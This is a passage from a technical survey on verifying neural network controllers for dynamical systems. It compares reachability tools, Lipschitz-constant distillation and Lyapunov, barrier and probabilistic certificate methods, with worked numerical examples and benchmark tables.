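The flowpipe has to cover the time between control steps because a run could cross the unsafe set between two readings. ReachNN uses Flow*, an existing tool for nonlinear differential equations, for step 2 and adds a new method for step 1. No algorithm can decide for every such closed loop which states the loop can reach, so all these tools compute over-approximations.

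### Why plain intervals blow up

The simplest enclosure of the controller's output is an interval. Take the one-state plant x(t+1) = 1.2·x(t) + u(t) with the controller u = −tanh(x), and let x start between −0.5 and 0.5. The output then lies between −0.46 and 0.46, and 1.2x lies between −0.6 and 0.6. Adding the two intervals gives a next state between −1.06 and 1.06, while the true range is −0.138 to 0.138.

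The interval calculation pairs x = 0.5 with u = 0.46, although the controller returns −0.46 at that state. It therefore treats the controller's correction as if it increased the deviation, the same mistake that made the growth factor g so pessimistic.

A line with an error band avoids this. Between −0.5 and 0.5, the line −0.95x differs from −tanh(x) by at most 0.013. The next state is therefore 1.2x − 0.95x = 0.25x, give or take 0.013. The table shows each method's bound on the state's distance from zero. A new line is fitted at every step.

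| Step | True range | Intervals | Line with error band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.138 | 1.06 | 0.138 |
| 2 | 0.028 | 2.06 | 0.029 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 3.44 | 0.006 |

For more complicated controllers, a polynomial replaces the line. Flow* also represents the reachable states as a polynomial plus an interval, called a Taylor model. The polynomial records how the current state and the control input depend on the initial state, so the correction still cancels the deviation several steps later. On the two-variable plant, with a network that mixes ReLU and tanh, the interval method's sets grew uncontrollably within 25 steps, but ReachNN proved that the plant reaches the target.

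Reachable-set estimates can also grow when the verifier ignores dependence between the state variables. Suppose a plant rotates its state by 45 degrees per step, and the verifier encloses each result in an axis-aligned box. The box becomes √2 times as wide at every step. After eight steps the states are back where they started, but the box is 16 times as wide. Entesari and colleagues name this growth, called the wrapping effect, as a particular difficulty of closed-loop verification over long periods.

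### ReachNN's polynomial and its error

ReachNN approximates the controller with a Bernstein polynomial. For a function f of one input between 0 and 1, the polynomial of degree d is

B(x) = sum over k = 0, …, d of f(k/d) · C(d,k) · xᵏ · (1 − x)^(d−k)

where C(d,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from d. The formula uses only the controller's outputs at d + 1 evenly spaced points, so it works for any activation function. For m inputs, the polynomial needs a grid of such points, which grows exponentially with m.

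The verifier also needs a guaranteed error bound, and Huang and colleagues give two. The first follows from the theory of Bernstein polynomials:

error ≤ (L/2) · √(1/d₁ + … + 1/dₘ) · longest side of the box

Quadrupling all degrees only halves this bound. The second bound is usually much tighter. It divides the box into small cells, measures the error at the centre of each cell and allows for what could happen in between:

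error ≤ largest error at the centres + L · diagonal of a cell

The controller's output can change by at most L times half a cell's diagonal between the cell's centre and any point in it. The proof assumes the same bound for the polynomial, so the two bounds add up to L times the full diagonal.

For the function |x| between −1 and 1, the degree-2 polynomial is (1 + x²)/2, and its largest error is 0.5, at x = 0. The first bound on this error is 0.71, and the second, with 200 cells, is 0.505.

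The proof of the second bound has a gap when the controller has several inputs. The polynomial's Lipschitz constant is at most L for one input, but it can exceed L in the Euclidean norm for several. For example, the function √(x₁² + x₂²) has a Lipschitz constant of 1 on the unit square, but its Bernstein polynomial of degree 1 in each input has a slope of √2 at the origin. With m inputs, the polynomial's constant can be as large as √m·L. Multiplying the cell term by (1 + √m)/2, which is about 1.21 for two inputs, corrects the bound.

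The cell term explains why L matters so much to ReachNN. To keep this term below a chosen precision, the tool needs

samples per axis = L · side length · √m / precision

For a box with sides of 0.1 and a precision of 0.001, this gives:

| L | Samples per axis, two variables | Total, two variables | Total, three variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.34 | 1,321 | 1.7 million | 4.2 billion |
| 100 | 14,143 | 200 million | 5.2 trillion |
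| 390 | 55,155 | 3.0 billion | 308 trillion |

The tool needs this many samples at every control step. A precision of 0.01 would reduce the number by a factor of 100 for two variables and 1,000 for three, but the wider error band would make the reachable sets grow faster. The formula can use a local Lipschitz bound for the current box, so a network that is steep only outside that box needs no extra samples.

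### Three verifiers compared

Fan and colleagues tested how much the Lipschitz constant matters to three verifiers. They used the same two-variable plant without the unsafe set, and trained networks with different Lipschitz bounds to copy one optimal controller. Besides ReachNN, they tested:

- Verisig, which handles smooth activation functions such as tanh. It rewrites each neuron as a differential equation, so that the network and the plant form one larger system.
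- Sherlock, which handles ReLU networks. It fits a polynomial to the controller and finds the largest error with a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. Here they represent whether a neuron is active.

| Verifier | Network | Lipschitz bound | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachNN | ReLU and tanh | 9.34 | Proof | 1,063 seconds |
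| ReachNN | ReLU and tanh | 100 | Unknown after 30 steps | 6,668 seconds |
| ReachNN | ReLU and tanh | 390 | Unknown after 5 steps | 13 hours |
| Verisig | tanh | 11.3 | Unknown after 22 steps | 11.5 seconds |
| Verisig | tanh | 100 | Unknown after 14 steps | 11.2 seconds |
| Verisig | tanh | 400 | Unknown after 5 steps | 3.0 seconds |
| Sherlock | ReLU | 8.3 | Proof | 6.0 seconds |
| Sherlock | ReLU | 50 | Proof | 6.0 seconds |
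| Sherlock | ReLU | 93.6 | Proof | 6.0 seconds |

ReachNN produced a proof only for the network with the smallest constant. Verisig does not use the constant in its calculations, but its sets still stayed tight for longer when the constant was small. Sherlock took the same time for all three networks, and its sets hardly grew with the constant. Its optimisation finds the error without sampling, so a steeper network does not need a finer grid. Fan and colleagues conclude that the growth in the other tools' sets came mainly from the over-approximation, not from the controllers themselves.

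The gain from a smaller Lipschitz constant therefore depends on the verifier. The comparison leaves some doubt about Sherlock, because the steepest network tested with it had a Lipschitz bound of only 93.6, while the other tools failed after 5 steps on networks with bounds of about 400. The comparison also includes only one network for each combination.

The verifiers can't be ranked from the table either, because each one checked different networks. In 2019, Huang and colleagues compared ReachNN with Sherlock and Verisig on the same controllers, for six plants with two to four state variables. ReachNN and Sherlock both verified all six ReLU controllers, but Sherlock took 3 to 139 seconds and ReachNN took 128 to 7,842. ReachNN and Verisig each verified six of the twelve controllers with only sigmoid or only tanh activations. Four of these were the same, so the two tools together verified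 eight.

### Distilling a controller until the proof succeeds

If a verifier cannot handle the teacher, a student with a smaller Lipschitz constant may be easier to verify. In an early test, Huang and colleagues used a cart that balances a pole. The teacher had a Lipschitz bound of 874.5, and ReachNN's error bound became too large to be useful by the 10th of 25 steps. They trained a student with a penalty on its Lipschitz bound, and its bound was 14.7. The student's reachable sets were much tighter, and it controlled the plant about as well as the teacher. However, the student also had a different architecture, with three layers of 50 neurons where the teacher had five layers, some only one or two neurons wide, so the smaller constant may not explain the whole improvement.

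Fan and colleagues kept the architecture the same in their car experiment. The car moves at constant speed and the network controls only its turning rate:

dx/dt = cos θ, dy/dt = sin θ, dθ/dt = u

ReachNN completed the proof for a student with a bound of 13.1, but not for networks with bounds of 100 and 244.3. The failed attempt on the network with a bound of 100 took 13,765 seconds, about three times as long as the successful proof.

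Verisig never produced a proof for the car. Fan and colleagues trained a separate tanh controller and distilled it twice. The three controllers had Lipschitz bounds of 348.6, 150.4 and 17.1, and Verisig stopped after 6, 14 and 18 steps respectively. Lowering the bound tripled the number of steps that Verisig could cover, but the full route takes 40 steps.

The successful proof is also limited to starting positions in a square with sides of 0.1 and headings within a range of 0.1 radians. The model has no disturbances or measurement errors.

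ReachNN* automates this process. If the answer is "unknown", the user can have the tool train a student with a smaller Lipschitz constant and verify that instead. On the two-variable plant with the unsafe set, verification of the original controller ran for 12,718 seconds without producing a proof, while verification of the student succeeded in 103 seconds. Huang and colleagues report this as a 123-fold speedup, but they leave out the time to train the student, which averaged 245 seconds across the benchmarks. With training included, the speedup was probably closer to 37-fold.

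The user had set the tolerance for the copying error to 0.4, which is loose. If this is a mean squared error, as in the tool's distillation method, the student's output could typically differ from the teacher's by more than 0.6. The proof is unaffected because the verifier checks the student, not the teacher. However, the student may behave differently from the teacher in ways that the specification does not cover, such as how much control input it uses.

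ReachNN* could already verify two controllers of another plant, which has four state variables, and distillation made these proofs faster. The time fell from 1,126 to 12 seconds for the ReLU controller, but only from 1,410 to 674 seconds for the one that mixes ReLU and tanh. In two other cases, both with tanh networks, distillation turned "unknown" into a proof, while the time hardly changed (from 76 to 70 seconds, and from 71 to 69).

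Even without distillation, ReachNN* is faster than ReachNN because it evaluates the samples in parallel on a graphics processor. Huang and colleagues report that this made verification 7 to 422 times faster. The two largest speedups in their table, 422 and 334 times, were for runs that ended without a proof. The largest speedup for a run that produced a proof was 112 times.

### Proofs for the Cocktail students

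Wang and colleagues also used Bernstein polynomials to verify their student networks. They treated the polynomial's error as an additional disturbance on the plant, so a tight error bound matters.

For the oscillator, they computed an invariant set, which guarantees safety for all time. This took about 32 minutes for the robust student, with a Lipschitz bound of 7.6, and around 11 hours for the directly distilled student, with a bound of 20.5. At equal precision, the number of samples grows with the square of the bound, which would account for a factor of about 7. The measured factor is about 20, and the higher polynomial degrees that the direct student needed may explain part of the difference. Despite the longer computation, the direct student's invariant set was smaller because its error bound was still slightly larger.

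Wang and colleagues then simulated 1,500 runs starting inside the robust student's invariant set, and all stayed safe. The runs they plotted settled near the state (0.5, 0) rather than at the origin. The proof allows this because it guarantees only that the state stays in the set.

For the three-variable plant, Wang and colleagues computed reachable sets over 15 control steps. Verification finished within minutes for the robust student, whose Lipschitz bound was 7.1. For the direct student, with a bound of 12.1, the program crashed with a memory error after 12 reachable-set computations. They attribute the crash to the larger Lipschitz constant. That is plausible, but a crash also depends on the program and the computer's memory, so it is weak evidence of how much harder the proof was.

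The initial set in this test measured 0.005 by 0.005 by 0.01, while runs may start anywhere in a cube with sides of 1. Covering the cube would take 4 million such boxes, and the earlier calculation for this plant showed that no controller could keep all of them safe.

None of these proofs covers measurement errors, for which Wang and colleagues relied on simulation. A proof would be harder because, if the readings can be off by e, the verifier has to widen the error band around the controller's output by up to L·e. With errors of up to 0.2 in both of the oscillator's readings, the error vector can have a length of 0.28. If the published bounds are in the Euclidean norm, this adds 2.1 to the band for the robust student and 5.8 for the direct one. Even the smaller increase has twice the effect of the largest random push. A small Lipschitz constant therefore helps with measurement errors with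 any verifier, provided the constant is a proven bound.

### Splitting boxes with a Lipschitz bound

ReachLipBnB, by Entesari and colleagues, uses the Lipschitz constant more directly, without a polynomial. It bounds how far the next state can extend in a given direction by evaluating the closed loop at the centre of a box and adding the constant times half the box's diagonal. If the bound is too loose, it splits the box and repeats the calculation on the smaller boxes.

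The one-state loop x(t+1) = 1.2·x(t) − 1.2·tanh(x(t)) shows how the bound improves. For x(t) between −1 and 1, the closed-loop map has a Lipschitz constant of about 0.70, as calculated earlier, and the largest possible next state is 0.286.

1. The centre of the whole interval is 0, where the next state is 0. The upper bound is 0 + 0.70·1 = 0.70.
2. Splitting at 0 gives two halves. In the right half, the centre is 0.5 and the next state there is 0.045. The bound is 0.045 + 0.70·0.5 = 0.40. The left half has a lower bound of this kind, 0.30.
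3. Splitting both halves again gives four quarters. The largest bound is now 0.138 + 0.70·0.25 = 0.31, for the quarter from 0.5 to 1.

The method also discards boxes that cannot contain the maximum. After the third round, it has found a state whose next state is 0.138. In the quarter from −1 to −0.5, no next state can exceed 0.04, so the method does not need to split that quarter again.

Using separate constants for the plant and controller gives a growth factor of 2.4, and the bound after the third round would still be 0.74. The method therefore relies on the closed-loop version of LipSDP described earlier, which works only for linear plants.

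The method reduces the wrapping effect by using rotated boxes. It simulates several runs and aligns the box at each step with the directions in which the simulated states spread most. It uses the simulations only to choose these directions. The bounds along them hold for all states, so the result is still a proof.

Entesari and colleagues tested the method on a double integrator (a mass moved by a force), using a small network trained to copy an MPC controller. They compared this network with a second one trained to have a lower Lipschitz constant. The table gives the number of branches the search created and the average time for five control steps.

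| Precision | Ordinary network | Network with a lower constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,100 branches, 0.99 seconds | 200 branches, 0.95 seconds |
| 0.01 | 4,300 branches, 1.20 seconds | 1,500 branches, 1.06 seconds |
| 0.001 | 8,800 branches, 1.52 seconds | 2,900 branches, 1.23 seconds |

The lower constant cut the number of branches by about two thirds or more, but the running time by only 4% to 19%. On a plant this small, each branch takes very little computation, and most of the time apparently goes into fixed work such as computing the Lipschitz constants. The savings might be larger for harder problems. The largest example was a quadrotor with six state variables, followed for 12 steps from a very small initial set, but that test was not repeated with a lower constant.

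### Verifiers in 2025 and 2026

The tools in these experiments date from 2018 to 2022. ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition for verification tools, has a category for closed loops with neural network controllers. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the four tools that took part in 2026:

| Tool | Enclosure of the network | Treatment of the plant |
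|---|---|---|
| CORA | Polynomial zonotopes, sets described by polynomials whose variables lie between −1 and 1 | Reachable sets of the same kind |
| CROWN-Reach | Linear upper and lower bounds | Taylor models, with splitting of the state space |
| immrax | Linear upper and lower bounds | A larger system, one trajectory of which bounds all states of the original |
| JuliaReach | Zonotopes, which are symmetric sets with flat sides | Taylor models |

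Verisig, ReachNN and NNV took part in earlier years of ARCH-COMP. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) reports speed-ups of up to tenfold for NNV and JuliaReach on one benchmark plant. POLAR, another current tool, represents both the network and the plant with Taylor models.

The competition's 12 benchmarks show what problems researchers now use to test these tools. In one, a car follows another that brakes suddenly, and the verifier has to prove that the distance between them stays safe for 5 seconds. In another, a network with 500 hidden neurons, distilled from an MPC teacher, steers a vehicle, and every run from a small initial set has to reach a target within 10 seconds. The organisers don't rank the tools, partly because the choice of benchmarks may favour some of them. The tools also don't all solve the same problem. For example, immrax assumes that the controller reacts continuously,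 while the benchmarks update the control input only at fixed intervals.

These tools enclose each activation function over the range of inputs it can receive, and none of the four descriptions mentions a Lipschitz constant. If the input of a ReLU neuron lies between −a and a, the tightest straight line above the function is a/2 too high at zero. Larger weights in earlier layers increase this error by widening the range, and larger weights in later layers amplify it. But if the input is always positive or always negative, the neuron is linear over that range and the error is zero, however steep the network is.

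A steep controller can therefore be easy for these tools. The controller u = −100x is linear, so linear bounds enclose it without error. On an interval of length 0.1, ReachNN would need 10,000 samples to reach a precision of 0.001, even though its polynomial would also match the controller exactly. For today's tools, steepness matters less than how much the slope changes within the current reachable set.

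A smaller Lipschitz constant should still help in many cases, since it limits how much the slope can change and often comes with smaller weights, but how much it helps is unclear. The competition uses fixed controllers, so its results don't measure the effect of a smaller constant. The large gains with ReachNN are not a reliable guide to the gains from distillation with CORA or CROWN-Reach. An engineer who plans to use one of these tools can test the effect by verifying two students with different constants before putting much effort into reducing L.

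Training the network for the verifier itself may be more effective than reducing L. CORA can train robust networks by passing zonotopes through them, as *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes. The calculations in immrax are differentiable end to end, so training can adjust the weights to improve a guarantee for the closed loop. Such methods reduce the over-approximation directly, whereas a smaller L may not make the sets tighter.

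Large networks and strongly nonlinear plants remain difficult. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, call scalability the central obstacle. They divide existing tools into two families. One computes the reachable sets step by step and loses too much precision. The other turns the plant and the network into a single mixed-integer program, which becomes too slow for large networks. Their own tool, CLIPPER, combines elements of both:

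1. It joins all control steps into one large graph, so that dependence between steps is not lost.
2. It encloses the plant's nonlinear terms between linear functions, just as other tools do with activation functions.
3. It passes linear bounds through the whole graph on a graphics processor.
4. If the result is too loose, it splits either the range of a state variable or the input range of a neuron, and computes the bounds again for each part.

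Akinwande and colleagues report significant improvements over earlier tools. CLIPPER's splitting resembles ReachLipBnB's, but CLIPPER handles nonlinear plants and uses no Lipschitz constant.

### What to do when the answer is "unknown"

"Unknown" means that the over-approximation overlaps the unsafe set, is not fully inside the target, or grew too large to continue. The controller may still be safe in any of these cases. In the car experiment, simulated runs suggested that all three networks met the specification, but ReachNN could prove it for only one.

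Even a "no" from a verification tool needs checking. ReachNN and ReachNN* both returned "no" for two controllers in the benchmark with four state variables, but Verisig proved that the same controllers bring the plant to its target. Unless one of the tools has an error, "no" here can only mean that the proof failed. A specific run that violates the specification is much better evidence that a controller fails to meet it.

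It makes sense to try the quickest remedies first:

1. *Search for a real failure.* Simulate many runs, including runs with harmful measurement errors if the specification allows them. CORA begins this way on most benchmarks. If a simulated run fails, CORA recomputes it with reachable sets, because simulations have numerical errors of their own. If the failure is real, the controller needs to change.
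2. *Find out why the sets grow.* Compare them with simulated runs at each step, then reduce one source of error at a time. If the error band around the controller's output is too wide, a higher polynomial degree, finer sampling or a tighter local Lipschitz bound may help. If the plant's flowpipe is too loose even with a narrow band, use shorter time steps in the plant calculation.
3. *Split the initial set.* The specification holds for the whole set if it holds for every part. Halving both sides of a two-dimensional box gives four smaller ones. Each needs a quarter of the samples in ReachNN's first step, so the total for that step stays the same while the polynomials fit better. Any parts that remain unknown show where the problem lies. With six state variables, however, halving every side gives 64 parts.
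4. *Try another verifier.* The eight proofs from ReachNN and Verisig together, compared with six from either one, show that a different method can succeed on the same controller.
5. *Train another student.* Reduce its Lipschitz constant, its size or both. The new student then needs the same closed-loop tests as the old one, because it may be easier to verify only because it reacts too weakly.

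## Verifying stability and safety with certificate functions

A reachability verifier follows the closed loop step by step, so its approximation errors can build up. A certificate function avoids this by assigning a number to every state, so that the verifier only has to check how the number changes in a single control step. If the number falls from every state in a region that the loop cannot leave, it keeps falling at all later steps, so the proof covers any number of steps. It is hard to find such a function and to check it at infinitely many states. Many researchers now train a second neural network to serve as the certificate.

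### Lyapunov and barrier conditions

Let x⁺ be the state one control step after x. A Lyapunov function V for an equilibrium at the origin satisfies

V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other x

V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x), with κ between 0 and 1

V decreases by at least a fraction κ at every step, so the state converges to the origin. In continuous time, the second condition becomes ∇V(x)·dx/dt ≤ −κ·V(x), where ∇V is the gradient of V.

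A barrier function h proves safety without convergence. It is negative at every unsafe state, and whenever h(x) ≥ 0 it satisfies

h(x⁺) ≥ (1 − α)·h(x), with α between 0 and 1

In continuous time, the barrier condition becomes ∇h(x)·dx/dt ≥ −α·h(x), so h may fall towards zero but never below it. On the one-state plant x(t+1) = 1.2·x(t) + u(t), the controller u = −0.2x leaves every state unchanged, so the closed loop has barrier functions but no Lyapunov function.

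A Lyapunov condition usually holds only in part of the state space. With u = −1.2·tanh(x), the control input on the same plant never exceeds 1.2 in magnitude. V(x) = |x| then decreases only within a distance of almost 6 from the origin, and beyond that the state grows. The set of states with V(x) < 5.9 is invariant, but a verifier that requires V to decrease everywhere between −10 and 10 would reject this valid certificate. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, therefore check a weaker condition on a box around the set. For each x in the box, either V decreases and x⁺ stays in the box, or V(x) is at least a chosen level c. This proves convergence from every state in the box with V(x) < c.

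### The grid check

A computer can test the decrease only at finitely many states, and Lipschitz constants extend the result to the states in between. Let L be the controller's constant, L_V the constant of V, and L_f the constant of the plant's next state with respect to state and control input together, all in the 1-norm. If x changes by d, then:

1. The control input changes by at most L·d, so state and input together change by at most (1 + L)·d.
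2. The next state changes by at most L_f·(1 + L)·d.
3. V(x⁺) changes by at most L_V·L_f·(1 + L)·d, and V(x) by at most L_V·d.

The difference V(x⁺) − V(x) therefore changes by at most K·d, where

K = L_V·(L_f·(1 + L) + 1)

Suppose every state in the region lies within a distance τ, the mesh radius, of some grid point. If V decreases by more than K·τ at every grid point, it decreases everywhere in the region.

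If L_V = 2 and L_f = 1.1, controllers with the Lipschitz bounds of the two oscillator students from *Cocktail* (20.5 and 7.6, treated here as 1-norm bounds) have K = 49.3 and K = 20.9. For the same decrease of V, the second controller allows a mesh radius 2.36 times as large, which reduces the number of grid points about 5.6-fold with two state variables and 31-fold with four.

The saving can be much smaller if one bounds the plant more carefully. In the oscillator's safe square, the next state changes by at most 1.45 times a change in the state and only 0.05 times a change in the control input. With separate constants,

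K = 2·(1.45 + 0.05·L + 1)

which is 6.95 for the first student and 5.66 for the second. Both grids are now far coarser, and the smaller L reduces the number of points only 1.5-fold. A low Lipschitz constant helps this check most when the control input has a strong effect within one step.

A lower L can also make the check harder, because a weak controller makes V decrease more slowly. The table shows this for u = −kx on the one-state plant, with V(x) = |x|, L_f = 1.2 and a mesh radius of 0.01.

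| k (= L) | K | Decrease of V per step | Check passes only beyond this distance from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 4.36 | 40% | 0.109 |
| 1.2 | 3.64 | 100% | 0.036 |
| 0.6 | 2.92 | 40% | 0.073 |
| 0.3 | 2.56 | 10% | 0.256 |

The controller with the smallest K has the largest unproven region, because the region's size depends on K divided by the rate of decrease. An engineer should therefore compute both quantities before lowering L to help the proof.

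### Why the equilibrium needs separate treatment

At the equilibrium, x⁺ equals x, so V does not decrease and the check fails on any grid. Close to the equilibrium, V decreases by less than K·τ, so the check fails there too. Verifiers therefore usually exclude a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium. The proof then shows that the loop enters a slightly larger sublevel set around this neighbourhood and stays there, but not that it converges to the equilibrium. In discrete time, the verifier also has to check that no single step from the neighbourhood leaves this set. If the loop is smooth, a separate analysis of its linearised equations can prove convergence within the neighbourhood.

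Another approach is to allow a small tolerance. In one example, Li and colleagues require V(x⁺) − 0.9·V(x) to be below 10⁻⁶ instead of at most zero. V can then settle at a value of up to 10⁻⁵, since 0.9·10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁵.

### Logarithmic certificates for random disturbances

When disturbances are random, a useful guarantee is often a probability. Badings and colleagues prove that the loop reaches a target without entering an unsafe set with probability at least p. The standard certificate for this is a positive function V with three properties:

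- V is at most 1 at every initial state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state.
- Until the loop reaches the target, V decreases on average at every step.

If a positive quantity decreases on average, the probability that it ever rises from 1 to 1/(1 − p) is at most 1 − p. For p = 99.9999%, V must therefore be at least a million at unsafe states. If an unsafe state lies at a distance of 1 from an initial state, L_V is at least 999,999, which makes the required grid too fine to be practical.

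The logarithmic certificate W replaces V by its logarithm. It is at most 0 at initial states and at least log(1/(1 − p)) at unsafe ones, which is only 13.8 for the same p. The decrease condition becomes

log(average of exp(W(x⁺))) < W(x)

This is stricter than requiring W to decrease on average, because the exponential gives more weight to rare large values, but the benefit of the smaller range far outweighs this drawback. Suppose p is 99.99%, W has K = 20, and the mesh radius is 0.001. At a state with W = 5, the original V = exp(W) is 148. The logarithmic check passes if the average of V after one step is below 145.5. The ordinary check would subtract a safety margin of 200, which is more than V itself, so it could not pass. Matching the logarithmic check would require a mesh more than 60 times finer in every dimension.

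The method alternates between training the controller and its certificate and checking whether the certificate's conditions hold. If a cell fails only because the mesh is too coarse, the verifier splits that cell. If a state truly violates a condition, the verifier returns it as a training example, and training adjusts both the certificate and the controller.

The table lists the average time and the highest probability proved in at least eight of ten runs. Each run was limited to 30 minutes. All four plants have two state variables. The tighter Lipschitz bound is the weighted-norm bound described earlier.

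| Plant | Standard certificate | With tighter Lipschitz bound | With tighter bound and logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 99.9% (699 s) | 99.99% (545 s) | 99.9999% (42 s) |
| Linear system, harder layout | none | none | 99.9999% (175 s) |
| Pendulum | 80% (721 s) | 90% (191 s) | 99.9999% (137 s) |
| Collision avoidance | 80% (252 s) | 99% (391 s) | 99.9999% (137 s) |

Even with the logarithm, the grid grows rapidly with the number of state variables. With three variables, the method proved 99.9999% for a triple integrator in about 8 minutes, but for a planar robot it reached 99.99% and failed at 99.9999%. With four variables, it proved 99.99% within 90 minutes in only five of ten runs.

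The controllers in these tests came from reinforcement learning with a penalty on the Lipschitz constant. Badings and colleagues also started from controllers trained without the penalty by four other algorithms. On the linear system with the easier layout, average proof times for these controllers ranged from 55 to 338 seconds across the four algorithms, compared with 42 seconds for the controllers trained with the penalty. The algorithms and settings also differed, so these times do not isolate the penalty's effect. But the proofs still succeeded, so a low initial constant is not essential when the procedure can change the controller.

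### Lyapunov functions that allow for disturbances

*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (July 2026) trains a Lyapunov function and a controller together, for plants of the form

dx/dt = f(x, u) + G·d

The disturbance d may vary with time and state, but its size never exceeds a known function ε(x). The matrix G determines where it acts on the plant. Since the worst disturbance pushes V upwards as fast as it can, the verifier checks

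∇V·f(x, u(x)) + ‖∇V·G‖·ε(x) ≤ −ω(x)

where ω is a small positive function. The condition has to hold outside a ball of radius μ around the origin, because a persistent disturbance keeps pushing the state away from the origin. If a sublevel set contains this ball and lies within the verified region, it is invariant, and runs that start in it end up within a bounded distance of the origin.

The verifier splits the region into boxes and bounds the condition on each. A bound that uses only a Lipschitz constant has an error proportional to the width of the box. If the verifier also uses the gradient at the centre and a limit on the second derivatives, the error shrinks with the square of the width. For a smooth function of four state variables on a unit cube, with all constants equal to 1 and a required precision of 0.001, the worst-case number of boxes is 16 trillion with the Lipschitz constant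 alone and 16 million with second derivatives. A limit on the second derivatives is easy to calculate from the weights of sandwich, orthogonal and spectrally normalised layers.

The table shows results for two-layer Lyapunov networks on a single GPU. The last column gives the share of the tested region that the controller keeps invariant, with the share for a linear-quadratic regulator in brackets.

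| Plant | State variables | Controller's Lipschitz limit | Time for the decrease check | Invariant share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 38 | 0.7 s | 72% (23%) |
| Unicycle on a circular path | 2 | 3 | 1.9 s | 62% (51%) |
| Third-order system | 3 | 12.5 | 1.3 s | 40% (0.1%) |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 84 | 13 s | 5.4% (0.2%) |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 24 | 8.4 min | – |
| Robot arm | 8 | 3 | 9.5 h | – |

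The decrease check using Lipschitz constants alone ran for more than 4 hours on the cart-pole and more than 12 hours on the arm without finishing. It took 0.2 seconds on the pendulum, so the extra derivatives are not always worth computing for small plants.

The researchers also varied the Lipschitz limit of V. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 cut the time for the arm from 9.5 to 5.1 hours. A Lyapunov function remains valid when multiplied by a positive constant, so in principle V can always be scaled down to meet the lower limit. But the tolerance stayed at 10⁻⁶, which is coarser relative to a smaller V, so part of the speedup may come from lost precision. The researchers did not vary the controller's Lipschitz limit, but their bound includes it, multiplied by the size of the box, so lowering it might also speed up the proof.

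The tolerance can also make a reported success inconclusive. The program reports success if its lower bound is at least zero or if its upper and lower bounds are within 10⁻⁶ of each other. For the three largest plants, the decrease ω required at the edge of the excluded ball is smaller than 10⁻⁶, so a success under the second rule would not prove that V decreases there. Anyone using the program should check which rule ended the run.

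The certificate also does not cover measurement errors, because it only accounts for disturbances that act on the plant. For the pendulum at rest, the proof allows a disturbance of 0.1 newton metres. If the controller has a Lipschitz limit of 38, a measurement error of 0.0026 can change its output by that much. Halving the limit would double the tolerable error, but the limit must stay above 9.8 because the controller needs a steeper slope than that to hold this pendulum upright. The researchers suggest filtering the measurements instead, but as with LipsNet++, the proof would then have to include the filter's memory.

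### Bound propagation with branch and bound

The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN checks the same conditions without a Lipschitz constant. It treats the plant, controller and certificate as one function, and first uses gradient steps from many starting points to search for a state that violates the condition. If it finds none, it computes a linear lower bound on the decrease of V and splits any box where this bound is not positive everywhere, much as CLIPPER does for reachable sets. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. Linear bounds preserve the relation between the state and the control input, which a Lipschitz constant discards. For x between 0.5 and 1 on the one-state plant with u = −1.2·tanh(x), the decrease of V(x) = |x| is 1.2·tanh(x) − 0.2·x. Replacing tanh with the straight line between its endpoints gives a lower bound of 0.45, which verifies the condition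 without splitting the interval. The grid check has K = 3.64 and a mesh radius of 0.25, so it requires a decrease of 0.91 at the centre. The actual decrease there is 0.61, so the check passes only after splitting the interval.

Training can also improve these bounds directly, as with immrax. Li and colleagues report that, for a planar quadrotor, a model trained this way was five times faster to verify than one trained only on counterexamples.

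The 2026 work on robust Lyapunov functions tested alpha-beta-CROWN on its own networks. For the pendulum, alpha-beta-CROWN took 4.4 seconds to check the decrease condition, and the new method took 0.7 seconds. For the other five plants, alpha-beta-CROWN returned invalid numbers or an internal error. Both tools took about 10 seconds to prove that V is positive for the arm. These tests come from work that proposes a competing method, and software failures are weak evidence about what bound propagation can do.

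Bound propagation can also cover measurement errors if the verifier treats the error δ as an extra input:

x⁺ = f(x, u(x + δ))

For bounded disturbances, Li and colleagues give the condition V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) + ν, which must hold for every allowed disturbance. V then stays below c as long as ν/κ is at most c. With κ = 0.1 and ν = 0.02, V can remain as high as 0.2. The same argument applies to measurement errors, but it requires a larger search because errors in both readings turn a problem with two variables into one with four.

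A counterexample from this verifier shows that the certificate is wrong, but the controller may still be safe. If the verifier runs out of time, the remaining boxes often indicate the cause. If they cluster around the equilibrium, the excluded neighbourhood needs to be larger. If they lie along the edge of the sublevel set, c needs to be smaller. If they are spread over the whole region, V probably decreases too slowly and needs more training.

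### Quadratic constraints on the activations

For linear plants, one can often prove stability without any boxes, using the same kind of slope constraint as LipSDP. Consider the one-state loop again, written as x⁺ = 1.2·(x − a) with a = tanh(x). For x between −1 and 1, a lies between 0.76x and x, so

(a − 0.76x)·(x − a) ≥ 0

Let V(x) = x². Adding twice this product to the change in V can only raise it, so

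V(x⁺) − V(x) ≤ 1.44·(x − a)² − x² + 2·(a − 0.76x)·(x − a)
= −0.56·(x − a)² + 0.48·x·(x − a) − x²
≤ −0.76·x²

V therefore decreases at every state in the interval except the origin. No neighbourhood has to be excluded, because both sides shrink with x².

The proof depends on the lower slope limit, as in the closed-loop version of LipSDP. Restricting the region raises this limit, so the proof may succeed on a smaller region even if it fails on a larger one.

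For a larger network, a semidefinite program can be used to find one factor per neuron and a quadratic Lyapunov function. Its size depends on the number of neurons and state variables, so it doesn't grow exponentially as a grid does. As with LipSDP, a few hundred neurons should be manageable. Nonlinear plants need additional constraints for their own nonlinear terms. Li and colleagues say that semidefinite programs scale poorly, partly because these programs make little use of graphics processors. If the program has no solution, it doesn't provide a state to examine. The cause may be an unstable loop, slope limits that are too loose or a Lyapunov function that needs more than quadratic terms.

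### When a smaller Lipschitz constant is worth the lost performance

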